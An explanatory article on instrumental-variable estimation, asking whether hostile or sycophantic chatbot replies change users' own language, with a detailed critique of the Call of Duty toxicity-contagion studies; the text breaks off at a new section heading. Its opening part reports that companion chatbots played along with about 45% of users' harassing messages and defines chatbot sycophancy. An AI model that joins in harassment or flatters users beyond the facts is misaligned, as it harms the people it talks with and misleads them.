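# Instrumental variables for estimating whether chatbot outputs change users' own language, and when the instrument is invalid

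## What an instrumental variable is and why chatbot logs call for one

An instrumental variable is something that changes how likely people are to receive a treatment and has no other link to the result a researcher wants to explain. A standard example is a draft lottery number, which helps decide who has to join the army. Economists, epidemiologists and political scientists use instrumental variables when people partly choose their own treatment. Comparing treated and untreated people would then mix the treatment's effect with other differences between the two groups.

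This difficulty is acute with chatbots because a chatbot's answer depends on what the user typed, so a user who receives insults or flattery may well have helped to bring them about. Instrumental variables are a well-established method, but as of December 2026, no published study appears to have used a valid instrument to estimate how harmful or sycophantic chatbot output affects users' own language. A chatbot is sycophantic when it affirms a user's views or actions beyond what the facts warrant.

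Suppose a company searches its chat logs and finds that users who received hostile replies write more hostile messages over the following week than users who received none. The replies may have made those users more hostile, but the difference could also have other causes. Some of the users asked for hostility, perhaps by setting up a role-play with an abusive character, and people who enjoy that sort of exchange may write more hostile messages anyway. Others were hostile first and drew a hostile reply. In other conversations, a bad mood or a heated topic made both sides' language more hostile.

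*Exposure*, written D, means that a user receives chatbot output with a stated feature, here hostility. *Outcome language*, written Y, is a measured feature of what the user writes or says after the exposure, here whether the user sends any hostile message in the following week. Hostile messages are a kind of *toxic language*, which includes insults, harassment and hate speech, as each study's classifier or raters define them. *Confounding* means that something else causes both D and Y, as a bad mood or a taste for abusive role-play might. *Two-way causation* means that the exposure and the user's language affect each other.

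In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined logs of 777,453 English conversations with 25 language models. The conversations took place from April to August 2023, largely on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models. The researchers studied what follows a chatbot's apology rather than a hostile reply, but they faced the same problem. Users turned hostile after 3.16% of apologies and 1.66% of other replies. With controls for such things as refusals and message length, the odds of hostility were 1.56 times as high after an apology. Adding a control for hostility in the user's previous message lowered the ratio to 1.25, so a good part of the pattern reflected hostility that was already there.

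Comparing whole models gave the opposite result, since the models that apologised more received less hostility. Zeng and colleagues make no causal claim, and they attribute most of the differences between models to the people each model attracts. The share of users whose first message contained harassment ranged from 0.20% on one model to 7.03% on another, and the replies in those conversations can't have caused that difference because they came after the first message.

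The logs of companion chatbots suggest that users influence the chatbots. In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 30,000 conversations that users of apps such as Replika and Character.AI had posted to Reddit as screenshots in 2022 and 2023. They recorded the turn in which each side's language first crossed a threshold for harassment. In the first turn, 827 users and 679 chatbots crossed it, and in the second, 529 users and 780 chatbots did. The chatbots played along with about 45% of the users' harassing messages. It is harder to tell how much the chatbots' language then changed the users', because the screenshots average only five or six turns, people tend to post the striking ones, and anything said before the first visible message is missing.

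Matching users on topic, earlier hostility and other measured variables removes those differences between them but does not remove unmeasured ones. Zeng and colleagues could not match by individual user because their data have no user identifiers. In *Uncovering the Viral Nature of Toxicity in Competitive Online Video Games*, Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez (2024) faced the same mixture of mutual influence and self-selection among Call of Duty players and used an instrument to address it.

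### The instrument and its four conditions

Suppose the company flips a coin for each new user, assigning chatbot A on heads and chatbot B on tails, and A gives hostile replies more often. What users type also affects the replies, so the flip changes only their chance of receiving hostile ones. The result of the flip, Z, is a valid instrument for the effect of hostile replies if four conditions hold.

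The first is that the instrument must change exposure. The measured effect of Z on D is called the *first stage*. If users of A and B received hostile replies equally often, we could not use the coin to learn what effect such replies have.

*Independence* requires the instrument to be as good as randomly assigned, and so unrelated to users' other traits. Assigning users to A or B with a fair coin meets this requirement. If users picked A or B themselves, independence would probably fail, because people who want a rude chatbot would mostly choose the rude one.

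The *exclusion restriction* requires that the instrument affect the outcome only through the exposure under study. Here, the coin must affect users' language only through hostile replies. If A is also slower than B, and slowness makes people irritable, the condition fails even if the coin is fair. Imbens and Angrist (1994), in *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects*, make the general point that random assignment of the instrument does not by itself guarantee that the instrument is unrelated to the outcomes people would have with and without the treatment.

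*Monotonicity* is the condition that the instrument never raises exposure for some people while lowering it for others. Here, anyone who would receive a hostile reply from B must also receive one from A. Imbens and Angrist show how easily this can fail with an example of two officials who screen applicants for a social programme. One official admits more people overall, but if the two weigh several criteria differently, the stricter one will still admit some applicants whom the lenient one would reject. Similarly, if A is harsh about video games and B about politics, a user who only argues about politics may receive hostility from B and none from A, even though A is more hostile on average.

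Researchers can directly check only the first stage, by counting hostile replies on each chatbot. They have to argue for the other three conditions (independence, exclusion and monotonicity) from how the product works. Comparing the measured traits of A's users and B's users can reveal a failure of independence, but it can't rule out differences in unmeasured traits. Hernán and Robins (2006) state in *Instruments for Causal Inference* that independence and exclusion cannot be verified from data, and Imbens and Angrist call monotonicity "fundamentally untestable".

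However, data can sometimes show that the conditions don't all hold. If they do all hold and the two groups are equally large, A must have at least as many users as B who both received a hostile reply and later wrote hostile messages. This is because anyone who would receive a hostile reply on B would also receive one on A, and it would affect them the same way on both. A researcher who finds clearly more such users on B knows that at least one condition has failed, but not which. *Robust Identification in Randomized Experiments with Noncompliance* (2024) proposes bounds on the effect for cases where the data reject the assumptions jointly.

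### The ratio estimator

The arithmetic starts from a simple model of a user's language:

Y = α + βD + ε

Here β is the effect of exposure, for the moment the same for everybody, and α is a constant. The error term ε stands for everything else that makes a person's language more or less hostile. In raw logs D and ε move together, since angry people both write angrily and receive angrier replies, so comparing exposed with unexposed users does not recover β. The instrument allows a different comparison. Average the equation over the users of each chatbot:

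average Y on A = α + β × (exposure rate on A) + average ε on A

average Y on B = α + β × (exposure rate on B) + average ε on B

Subtract the second line from the first and α drops out. If independence and exclusion hold, the average of ε is the same on both chatbots and drops out too. Dividing what remains by the difference in exposure gives the estimator:

β = (average Y on A − average Y on B) / (exposure rate on A − exposure rate on B)

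Now put in numbers, which are invented. The coin sends 10,000 users to each chatbot. On A, 30% of users receive a hostile reply; on B, 10% do. In the following week 4.0% of A's users and 3.0% of B's users write hostile messages. The estimate is

(0.040 − 0.030) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05

or 5 percentage points per exposure. In head counts, chatbot A produced 2,000 more exposed users than B and 100 more users who wrote hostile messages, and 100 is 5% of 2,000.

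The numerator, the difference of 1 percentage point between A's users and B's users, is called the *intention-to-treat effect*. It is the effect of being assigned to a condition, whatever exposure followed, and estimating it requires far weaker assumptions than estimating the ratio. Assigning users by a fair coin is enough to make the difference a valid estimate of the effect of giving people A instead of B, whether through hostile replies or any other route. For a company choosing between the two chatbots, it may be the more useful number. The researcher needs exclusion and monotonicity only to divide by 0.20 and attribute the whole difference to hostile replies.

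*Two-stage least squares* does the same calculation with regressions. The first stage predicts exposure from the instrument, giving every user of A a predicted exposure of 0.30 and every user of B 0.10. The second stage regresses the outcome on that prediction. The outcome rises from 0.03 to 0.04 as predicted exposure rises from 0.10 to 0.30, so the slope is again 0.05. With a single coin flip as the instrument and no background variables, this slope always equals the ratio exactly. The regression form is useful when a study has several instruments, an instrument with many values, or background variables to hold constant.

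### Whose effect the ratio measures

So far we have assumed that β is the same for every user, but it probably varies. Some users will shrug off a hostile reply, while others will carry the hostility into their next ten messages. Imbens and Angrist showed what the ratio still measures when effects differ. Under monotonicity, users fall into three groups according to the replies they would receive on each chatbot. The table gives one set of numbers consistent with the totals in the example.

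| Group (users per chatbot) | Hostile reply on A | Hostile reply on B | Write hostile messages on A | Write hostile messages on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always exposed (1,000) | yes | yes | 210 | 210 |
| Compliers (2,000) | yes | no | 120 | 20 |
| Never exposed (7,000) | no | no | 70 | 70 |
| All (10,000) | 3,000 users | 1,000 users | 400 | 300 |

The *compliers* are people whose exposure changes because the instrument changes. Their share of users, 20%, is the first stage. People in the top row receive hostility from either chatbot, perhaps because they ask for it, and people in the third row receive none from either. If the exclusion restriction holds, the coin does not affect the language of those two groups, so they cancel out when the researcher subtracts B from A. The subtraction leaves the 100 extra hostile writers among 2,000 compliers. The ratio is therefore the average effect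 of exposure among compliers, which Imbens and Angrist named the *local average treatment effect*.

The table also shows that the raw comparison can greatly overstate the effect. Across both chatbots, 540 of the 4,000 users who received a hostile reply (13.5%) later wrote hostile messages, compared with 1.0% of the other 16,000 users. This gap of 12.5 percentage points is two and a half times the effect on compliers, mostly because the always-exposed group is so hostile to begin with.

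In the second founding paper, *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables*, Angrist, Imbens and Rubin (1996) connected this result to the general theory of experiments in which people do not always follow their assignment. They applied it to the Vietnam-era draft lottery, with the lottery number as the instrument, military service as the exposure and death as the outcome. The compliers were men who served only because of their lottery number. Volunteers, who would have served anyway, do not contribute to the estimate. They warn that without the assumptions, the ratio of the two intention-to-treat effects cannot be interpreted as an average causal effect.

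No one can identify the individual compliers. A user of A who received a hostile reply may belong to the first or second row of the table, because the logs don't show what B would have written to the same person. Hernán and Robins consider this a weakness of the method, since a policy-maker learns the effect for a group whose members can't be identified.

In conversations, the compliers may also be an unusual group. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, imagine an experimenter randomly assigning a therapist and an internet troll to an uncivil chatbot. The therapist calms the exchange and meets little incivility, while the troll answers with an insult and the exchange escalates. Only people like the troll are compliers, so the experiment can reveal how incivility affects people who respond in kind, but very little about how it would affect the therapist.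 The company's figure of 5 points likewise applies only to users who would receive hostility from A but not from B, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for the 7,000 who would receive none from either.

If monotonicity fails, there is a fourth group, the *defiers*, who receive a hostile reply on B and none on A. Suppose 500 of each 10,000 users are defiers and 2,500 are compliers, and that exposure raises hostile writing by 25 points among defiers and 5 points among compliers. The first stage is still 20 points, so it doesn't reveal the defiers. Compared with B, chatbot A produces 125 more hostile writers among the compliers and 125 fewer among the defiers, so the estimate is zero even though hostile replies made both groups more hostile. de Chaisemartin (2017) describes the estimate in such cases as a weighted difference between the effects in the two groups and warns that it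 can be very misleading. A researcher who cannot defend monotonicity can either assume that exposure affects everyone equally, in which case defiers don't bias the estimate, or replace the single estimate with upper and lower bounds on the average effect for all users. Hernán and Robins recommend computing such bounds at least as a supplement, though they are often wide.

### How a small first stage magnifies any flaw

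A fair coin secures independence, but a researcher working with ordinary logs will rarely be sure of either independence or exclusion. It helps to know how much damage a small violation does. Angrist (2014), in *Instrumental Variables (Take 2)*, writes the ratio in terms of covariances, which measure how far two variables move together: β = Cov(Y, Z) / Cov(D, Z). This holds when the instrument is unrelated to the error term. To see what happens otherwise, take the covariance of each side of Y = α + βD + ε with Z, keep the term in ε, and divide by Cov(Z, D). In a large sample,

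estimate = β + Cov(Z, ε) / Cov(Z, D)

The second term is the error. Its numerator measures the flaw in the instrument, which can arise because the instrument is related to users' traits or because it affects their language by a second route. Its denominator is the first stage, up to a scaling factor that cancels. For a coin flip, the error equals the difference in average ε between the two chatbots, divided by the difference in exposure.

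In the slow chatbot example, suppose A's slowness irritates the 7,000 users who never receive a hostile reply, and the share of them who write hostile messages rises from 1% to 2%. That adds 70 hostile writers on A, so the estimate becomes 170/2,000, or 8.5 points instead of 5. The error in the numerator is only 0.7 points, but dividing by 0.20 makes it 3.5 points in the estimate. The economist Jones has studied violations of this kind, in which the instrument affects people whose exposure it does not change.

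If the two chatbots had been more alike, with exposure at 12% and 10%, the same flaw would have produced an error of 35 points. Random noise grows in the same way. With 10,000 users on each chatbot, the standard error of the one-point difference in language is about a quarter of a point. Dividing by 0.20 raises it to about 1.3 points, while dividing by 0.02 raises it to about 13, too large to detect any plausible effect.

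Bound, Jaeger and Baker warn in *Problems with instrumental variables estimation* that when an instrument explains little of the exposure, even a weak relationship between the instrument and the error term can produce a large inconsistency, which more data will not remove. They add that in finite samples the estimates are biased in the same direction as those from ordinary regression, so a weak instrument tends to bring back the confounding it was meant to remove.

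Hernán and Robins discuss a study of whether one class of anti-inflammatory drugs causes less stomach bleeding than another, a question for which a randomised trial gives something close to the right answer. Researchers with observational data had used each doctor's previous prescription as the instrument, assuming that it reveals which class the doctor prefers and is otherwise irrelevant to the next patient. The first stage was 0.228, so any bias from a flaw in the instrument was multiplied by about 4.4. Among patients with arthritis, the trial had found 0.47 fewer cases of bleeding per hundred patients on the newer drugs. The raw comparison in the observational data gave 0.10 more, and the instrumental estimate was 1.81 fewer. The instrumental estimate had the right direction but was further from the trial's result than the raw comparison was. Doctors who favoured the newer drugs may also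 have prescribed stomach-protecting medicine more often, which would break the exclusion restriction. The discrepancy could also be due to chance, or to a difference in age between the patients in the two studies, which Hernán and Robins say an analysis stratified by age could assess.

In chatbot studies, the first stage, which is the instrument's effect on exposure, is likely to be small, at least for toxic output. *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, contains toxic replies in 3.0% to 5.8% of conversations, depending on the detection method. If randomly assigning users to one of two such chatbots changed exposure by 3 percentage points per conversation, the estimate would divide the effect of assignment on users' language by 0.03, so any bias in that effect from a flaw in the instrument would be multiplied by about 33.

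## How the Call of Duty studies estimated the spread of toxic speech

Call of Duty players, like chatbot users, influence the language they hear. They choose friends to play with, provoke strangers and answer insults with insults. Morrier and colleagues tried to isolate a teammate's influence on a player in the voice chat of the game Warzone. A second study, *How do the effects of toxicity in competitive online video games vary* (Morrier, Mahmassani and Alvarez, 2025), examined Modern Warfare III and distinguished opponents from teammates and friends from strangers.

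Activision, which publishes both games, screens voice chat with ToxMod, a program from the start-up Modulate. ToxMod analyses the transcribed words, volume, emotion and apparent intention of what players say, and flags six kinds of content, including hate speech, violent speech and sexual vulgarity. Morrier and colleagues count a player as toxic in a match if ToxMod flagged at least one thing that player said. This happened in about 0.25% of cases in Warzone and 0.08% in Modern Warfare III. They infer from these low rates that ToxMod mainly catches the most severe speech.

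The Warzone data come from September and October 2023 and contain 19.1 million observations, each of one player in one match. Players compete in pairs or in squads of three or four to be the last team standing. The Modern Warfare III data cover the month after the game's release on 10 November 2023. They contain 56.5 million observations of 4.5 million players in a mode where two equal teams compete for the most eliminations. The average player appears in about 12 matches. Activision funded the Modern Warfare III study and employed one of its three authors, according to an earlier version, *Uncovering the Effect of Toxicity on Player Engagement and its Propagation* (2024). The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't easily rerun the analysis.

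### Why two players' speech is jointly determined

Take a player j and a single teammate k in one match. Y is 1 if a player uses toxic speech and 0 otherwise. The Warzone model has one equation for each of them:

Yⱼ = αⱼ + βYₖ + εⱼ

Yₖ = αₖ + βYⱼ + εₖ

The constant α is now different for each player and stands for that person's usual tendency to use toxic speech. Economists call it a *fixed effect*. Here β is the effect of one player's toxic speech on the other's, and ε is again the error term. Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for Yₖ gives

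Yₖ = [β(αⱼ + εⱼ) + αₖ + εₖ] / (1 − β²)

Teammate k's speech depends partly on player j's own error term, εⱼ. If j swears after losing a fight and k swears back, a regression of j's speech on k's will attribute some of j's anger to k's influence. The economist Charles Manski named this the *reflection problem* in 1993, because it resembles watching a person and their mirror image and trying to work out which one moves the other.

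The same equations give the size of the distortion. If the two error terms are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the fixed effects have dropped out, the ordinary regression coefficient is 2β/(1 + β²), which is nearly twice the true effect when β is small. Shared events raise the coefficient further, since an opponent who insults both teammates may provoke both into toxic speech. Friends who team up to be abusive together also raise it.

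An instrument gets around the reflection by changing αₖ without changing εⱼ or αⱼ. A one-unit increase in αₖ then raises the teammate's speech by 1/(1 − β²) and the player's by β/(1 − β²). Dividing the second effect by the first gives β.

### A teammate's record with other people

For this purpose, Morrier and colleagues use a *leave-one-out record*, which is how often a speaker used toxic language in matches without the person being studied. If k played 40 matches without j, and ToxMod flagged k in two of them, k's record for studying j is 0.05. A speaker with a high record is more likely to be toxic in the present match, and j did not cause that tendency.

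In Warzone, the record covers every match the teammate played without j, and the exposure variable is whether the teammate used toxic speech in the present match. Players who have switched off voice chat still count as exposed, even though speech they don't hear can't spread to them, so Morrier and colleagues regard their Warzone estimates as conservative. For Modern Warfare III, they had data on which players each toxic statement reached, so exposure is the number of other players whose toxic speech reached j. The instrument is the sum of those other players' records, counting only earlier matches. The full model uses separate sums for teammates and opponents.

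They remove the fixed effects by subtracting each player's own average from the outcome, the exposure and the instrument. The estimate then depends on whether each player is more toxic than usual when teamed with someone whose record is worse than that of the player's usual teammates. A player who is always abusive and always plays with abusive people contributes nothing to the estimate.

The argument for the exclusion restriction is that the record omits the current match and any other matches the two players shared. A provocation in the current match that angers both players therefore can't affect the record, and neither can their relationship. The compliers are players who heard toxic speech because they happened to meet someone with a bad record. They don't include players who provoke others into abuse or players who mute the chat.

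The first stages differ greatly between the games. In Warzone, moving a teammate's record from 0 to 1 raises the chance of toxic speech in the present match by 0.17 to 0.26, depending on the sample. In Modern Warfare III, the corresponding coefficients range from about 0.008 for opponents to 0.045 for teammates in the same party (a group who chose to play together). Morrier and colleagues note that all their F statistics, which measure how reliably the instrument predicts exposure, are far above the customary minimum of ten, which is unsurprising with 56 million observations. A high F statistic rules out a chance relationship, but dividing by 0.008 still multiplies the effect of any flaw in the instrument by more than 100.

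### The estimates

The table gives the estimated rise, in percentage points, in a Warzone player's probability of using toxic speech when all of that player's teammates use it.

| Warzone sample | Average rate of toxic speech | Ordinary regression | Instrumental estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 0.264% | 3.75 | 7.37 | 2.11 |
| Algorithmically matched pairs | 0.102% | 1.85 | 2.91 | 1.18 |
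| Squads of four | 0.249% | 5.96 | 6.50 | 0.91 |
| All team sizes | 0.249% | 4.20 | 7.57 | 0.88 |

In a squad of four, a single toxic teammate accounts for a third of the effect, or about 2.2 points.

For Modern Warfare III, the estimates give the effect of hearing toxic speech from one other player. Players whose team lost had an average toxic speech rate of 0.088%, compared with 0.078% for players whose team won.

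| Source of the toxic speech | Effect when the player's team loses | Effect when it wins |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 13.81 | 5.49 |
| All teammates | 8.54 | 7.80 |
| Teammates in a different party | 2.08 | 1.63 |
| Teammates in the same party | 69.48 | 59.93 |

The 2024 version has the same estimates. In the published article's summary table, the win and loss columns are swapped in the two party rows, but the regression coefficients and the text agree on the order shown here. Morrier and colleagues conclude that toxicity spreads more when a team loses. Their estimates support this only for opponents, where the difference is 8.3 points with a standard error of 2.8. The differences for teammates are far too small to distinguish from chance.

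Splitting the results by match outcome creates another problem. Players speak before the result is decided, so toxic speech may affect who loses. The Warzone article cites research in which toxic behaviour disrupted teams' coordination and performance. If toxic teams lose more often, the players who heard abuse and still won are an unusual group, and comparing them with other winners no longer isolates the effect of what they heard.

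The second outcome in Modern Warfare III was the time until a player's next match, which averaged about four hours. Toxic speech from opponents lengthened it by 61 hours after a loss and 24 after a win. Toxic speech from teammates in the same party had no statistically significant effect. Morrier and colleagues suggest that toxic speech among friends is often not aimed at the listener, who joins in rather than leaving.

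### Chosen and assigned teammates

In both games, the estimated effect is larger among people who chose each other. In Modern Warfare III, the estimate for a friend is more than thirty times that for a stranger on the same team. Friends may have that much more influence, since people tend to get their sense of what is acceptable from those they feel close to. But the instrument may also be invalid for friends because they chose each other.

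Suppose a player has two regular partners, one foul-mouthed and one mild, and calls the foul-mouthed one when in the mood for an abusive evening. The player will then be more toxic than usual on the evenings when the partner's record is worse than usual, even if the partner's speech has no effect. Subtracting the player's average does not fix this, because the player's mood changes from one evening to the next. Leaving out the matches the two played together does not fix it either, because the partner was also abusive in other matches. Independence therefore fails. When an algorithm picks the teammate, the player's mood can't affect the choice.

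Morrier and colleagues have a reply to this. Relative to how common toxic speech is in each sample, they write, the Warzone effects are the same: 28.6 times the average rate among algorithmically matched pairs and 29.6 times among all pairs. They infer that the choice of teammates does not alter the result. (The second multiple seems to rest on the wrong average rate. The rate for pairs in the table, 0.264%, gives 27.9, which is just as close to 28.6.)

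The reply is partly persuasive. If hearing toxic speech multiplies a person's usual risk by a constant, the effect in points should be larger where toxic speech is more common, even without bias. The effect is also positive among assigned pairs alone, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5.2 points, so the choice of friends can't easily explain the whole effect.

Still, agreement between the two multiples is only weak evidence that players' choice of teammates does not bias the estimate. The interval for assigned pairs runs from 6 to 51 times the average rate, so a large difference could go unnoticed. The model also assumes that toxic speech adds a fixed number of percentage points to a player's probability, which gives no reason to expect equal multiples. If abusive friends seek each other out, this would raise both the average rate of toxic speech among chosen pairs and the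 bias in the estimate, and the multiple could stay the same. About a fifth of the "all pairs" observations are also of algorithmically matched pairs, so the comparison does not fully separate chosen pairs from assigned ones.

The Modern Warfare III results make the reply harder to accept. After a loss, the effect of a stranger on the same team is about 24 times the average rate of toxic speech, and the effect of a friend is about 790 times. People in parties use more toxic speech, but even if their rate were ten times the average, the effect of a friend would still be about 79 times that rate. The multiples therefore differ widely, whereas in Warzone their equality was the evidence that choosing one's teammates was harmless.

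The estimates for assigned teammates are a safer guide to the effect of another person's toxic speech. They are 2.91 points in Warzone and about 2 in Modern Warfare III, which is fairly consistent given that one measures a teammate's toxic speech and the other measures whether a player hears it. Both are still very large compared with average rates of about 0.1%.

### Later matches in the Warzone record

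The Warzone instrument uses all the teammate's matches without j, including those played after the match under study. In the Modern Warfare III article, the same three researchers explain why this is a mistake. A player's toxic speech may make the teammate more toxic in later matches with other people. If the instrument includes those later matches, the player's own behaviour affects it. The researchers call this a "backdoor" that violates the exclusion restriction.

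How much this matters depends on how long the influence lasts. Qian, Angst and Son (2025), in *GG or Rage Quit?*, studied toxicity across successive matches and found that longer breaks between matches did not curb explicit toxicity and increased the spread of implicit toxicity from teammates. This suggests the influence can outlast a match, but it does not show how long the influence lasts.

Even a little persistence would be a problem, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose one toxic match by j causes the teammate to be toxic in c extra later matches with other people. Let p be the share of matches in which a player is toxic, and n the number of matches in the teammate's record. One toxic match by j adds c/n to the record, so the covariance between the record and j's error term is about pc/n.

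The error formula from the previous section divides this by the covariance between the record and the teammate's present speech. If players differ in a stable tendency with variance v, that covariance is v. The record itself has variance v + p/n, because a record based on few matches is partly luck. The first-stage coefficient, γ, is then v/(v + p/n), which rearranges to v = (p/n) × γ/(1 − γ). Dividing pc/n by this gives

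error in the estimate ≈ c(1 − γ)/γ

For all Warzone pairs, γ is 0.22, so the error is about 3.5 times c. If one toxic match by the player caused the teammate to have 0.01 extra toxic matches later, the estimate would be too high by 3.5 points, nearly half of the 7.37-point estimate. Nobody has measured c, and the calculation ignores complications such as the subtraction of player averages. Recomputing the Warzone record from earlier matches only would have been easy and would show whether the concern is serious.

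The second study avoids most of this problem by using only earlier matches. A small part remains because the fixed effects subtract each player's average instrument over the whole month. That average includes later matches, and the player's behaviour today may have influenced the records of people he or she meets again. The resulting bias would tend to lower the estimate, and it shrinks as the number of matches per player grows.

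### Exposures missing from the data

For technical reasons, the data for Modern Warfare III are missing who heard 34.6% of the statements that ToxMod flagged. The gaps begin a week after the game's release and affect 35 to 65% of toxic statements on most days after that. Morrier and colleagues argue that if the gaps are random, the only bias they cause is a "dilution" of the coefficients, and that this must be negligible because exposure is so rare.

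In an ordinary regression, wrongly counting a third of exposed players as unexposed barely biases the estimate. Fewer than one player in a thousand hears toxic speech in a match, so the error hardly changes the average of the much larger unexposed group. But an instrumental estimate divides by the measured change in exposure. The error shrinks that change by a third, however rare exposure is, which makes the estimate too large.

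The general result takes a few lines. *Sensitivity* is the share of real exposures that the data record as exposures, and *specificity* is the share of unexposed cases that they record as unexposed. If the true exposure rate is r, the recorded rate is

sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

= (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × r

Now compare two groups with different values of the instrument. The first term is the same for both and cancels, so the recorded difference in exposure is the true difference times (sensitivity + specificity − 1). The effect on language in the numerator has not changed. Hence the instrumental estimate is the true effect multiplied by

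1 / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This assumes that, for a given true exposure, recording errors are unrelated to the instrument and to the outcome. If the logs in the coin-flip example had missed 34.6% of the hostile replies, the recorded exposure rates would have been 19.6% and 6.5% instead of 30% and 10%, and the estimate would have been 7.6 points instead of 5.

If the missing data in Modern Warfare III count as no exposure, sensitivity is about 0.654 and specificity about 1, and the published estimates are about 1.5 times too large. Correcting for this reduces the effect of opponents after a loss from 13.8 points to 9.0, that of strangers on the same team from 2.1 to 1.4, and that of friends from 69 to 45. The factor of 1.5 is approximate. A listener who heard several toxic statements from the same person still counts as exposed if the data for any one of them survived, which would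 make the inflation smaller. But only the first week has complete data, and players then had the shortest records on which to base the instrument. The later weeks may therefore carry more weight in the estimates than their share of the weeks, which would make the inflation larger.

Morrier and colleagues show that the relative frequency of exposure from friends, strangers and opponents stayed about the same after the gaps began. This supports their comparisons between sources, because all the estimates would be inflated by a similar factor, but the absolute sizes would still be too large. They also check the relative frequencies using complete exposure data for a random subset of matches from March and April 2024. Estimating the effects themselves on that subset would remove the inflation.

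Missed speech distorts the estimate less in Warzone, where the exposure and the outcome are both measures of toxic speech. If ToxMod misses half of all toxic speech, the measured changes in the teammate's speech and the player's speech both halve, so their ratio stays the same.

### Why the instrumental estimates exceed the ordinary ones

Reflection, shared provocations and the choice of like-minded friends should all make the ordinary regression estimate too high. In Warzone, it is lower than the instrumental estimate in every sample. If the true effect were 7.37 points, reflection alone would produce an ordinary coefficient of nearly 15 points, but the actual coefficient is 3.75. Morrier and colleagues attribute the smaller gap in squads of four to weaker reflection, but reflection would make the ordinary estimate higher than the instrumental one.

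Some of the gap between the two estimates may be due to chance. Among assigned pairs and in squads of four, they differ by less than one standard error of the instrumental-variable estimate. The difference is clear only when all team sizes are pooled, where it is 3.4 points with a standard error of about 0.9. Even so, the ordinary regression was expected to be biased upward, and the absence of that bias needs explaining.

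Angrist (2014), in *The perils of peer effects*, warns against treating such gaps as evidence of social influence. Many studies estimate peer effects by relating a person's outcome to that person's own characteristics and the group's average. Angrist shows that the apparent peer effect in these models comes from comparing an instrumental estimate with an ordinary one, and that the two can differ without any social influence. In one example, men's wages seem to rise by 2.9% for each additional year of average schooling in their state. When he added random noise to the data on the men's own schooling, that estimate rose to 4.6%.

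The Call of Duty model differs because its β is the instrumental estimate itself, not the gap between two estimates. Angrist's reasons for a gap still apply, including measurement error, selection and effects that vary between people. Measurement error is a strong candidate here. Suppose ToxMod wrongly flagged one player in a thousand per match. At a recorded rate of 0.25%, 40% of flags would be false alarms, and the ordinary coefficient would shrink by about that proportion because so many "exposed" players had heard nothing toxic. The instrumental estimate would barely change, since specificity would still be 0.999. Missed toxic speech also lowers the ordinary coefficient in Warzone without changing the ratio. ToxMod's mistakes could therefore create the gap even if the instrument were perfect.

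Other explanations for the gap are less favourable. A teammate with a long toxic record may say ten abusive things in a match where an occasional offender says one, but the exposure variable has the same value for both. Such a teammate may also sabotage the game, or be unpleasant in ways that ToxMod does not flag. If this behaviour makes the player swear, the exclusion restriction fails. A researcher can't tell from the gap alone which explanation is correct.

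Angrist's more basic objection is to regressing people's outcomes on the same outcomes of their peers. He reanalysed data on students at Dartmouth College, which assigns first-year roommates at random within groups of similar preferences. Roommates' grades were clearly correlated, with a coefficient of 0.11. Students' own SAT scores predicted their grades well, but their roommates' scores, which were fixed before they met, had no effect. He concludes that the correlation came from things the roommates shared, not from one influencing the other.

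He also describes a problem with adding an instrument to such a regression. If the instrument is the same for everybody in a group, the estimate is one by construction, because "everybody is somebody's roommate" and the same people supply both the exposure and the outcome. *The Use of Instrumental Variables in Peer Effects Models* (2019) states that the characteristic behind the instrument must vary within groups as well as between them. Warzone pairs generally meet this requirement, because the instrument for j is k's record and the instrument for k is j's. Parties are more doubtful, because friends who mostly play with the same few people will have similar records. If the whole circle becomes more abusive during the month, everyone's record and everyone's speech rise together. In the simplest version of this scenario, the estimate moves towards one whether or not anybody influences anybody.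 The estimates of 0.60 and 0.69 for friends are compatible with both this scenario and strong influence.

Angrist trusts research designs that separate the people under study from the peers who may affect them, and that vary a characteristic of the peers that was fixed beforehand. He adds that such studies have mostly found little. A researcher could come close to this design with Call of Duty data by taking players who join alone and relating their speech to the earlier record of whoever the algorithm assigns to them. The Warzone figures for assigned pairs imply that a teammate who is always toxic would raise a player's rate of toxic speech by about 0.6 percentage points (2.91 × 0.204) compared with one who never is. For a teammate who was toxic in one match out of ten, the rise would be 0.06 percentage points, on an average of 0.10%. This is an intention-to-treat effect, so it doesn't depend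 on the exclusion restriction, but the algorithm's choice must still be unrelated to the player's state of mind.

### Chance in matchmaking

An algorithm's choice of teammates is not necessarily random. Matchmaking may group people by skill or by the hour at which they play, and a player may be more irritable at two in the morning, when the available teammates are also worse. Liu, Ungar and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Civil Communication without Randomization*, dealt with this problem more directly on Roblox, a platform where users play in shared 3D worlds. They used the randomness that remains in how the platform assigns users to servers as a natural experiment in how civil a user's company is. Assignment to a more civil server could raise the time users spent by as much as 1.5% in some of the platform's games, and methods that ignored the selection of users into servers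 gave wrong answers.

The study measured time spent, not users' language, so it does not test whether toxic speech spreads. Its case for independence is stronger than that of the Call of Duty studies because it relies on how people were assigned rather than on their history. Exclusion is no easier to defend, because a server with civil users may be more pleasant in other ways. The two approaches could be combined by using chance in the matchmaking to determine whom a player meets, and that person's earlier record to measure how toxic he or she tends to be.

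Morrier and colleagues used instruments because they considered it impossible, for ethical and practical reasons, to expose players to toxicity at random. But researchers can hide toxic content at random. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to hide it from randomly chosen users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Those users spent less time on the sites, the opposite of what the Roblox and Modern Warfare III results would suggest. A game company that can detect toxic speech as players speak could similarly mute some of it for a randomly chosen half of players and compare what the two halves go on to say.

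## What counts as exposure and as a change in a user's language

In Call of Duty, players are exposed to what another person says. A chatbot user helps produce the text they are exposed to, so researchers have to specify which part of the exchange they treat as the cause and which part of the user's later writing they treat as the result.

### The parts of a conversation that a researcher can assign

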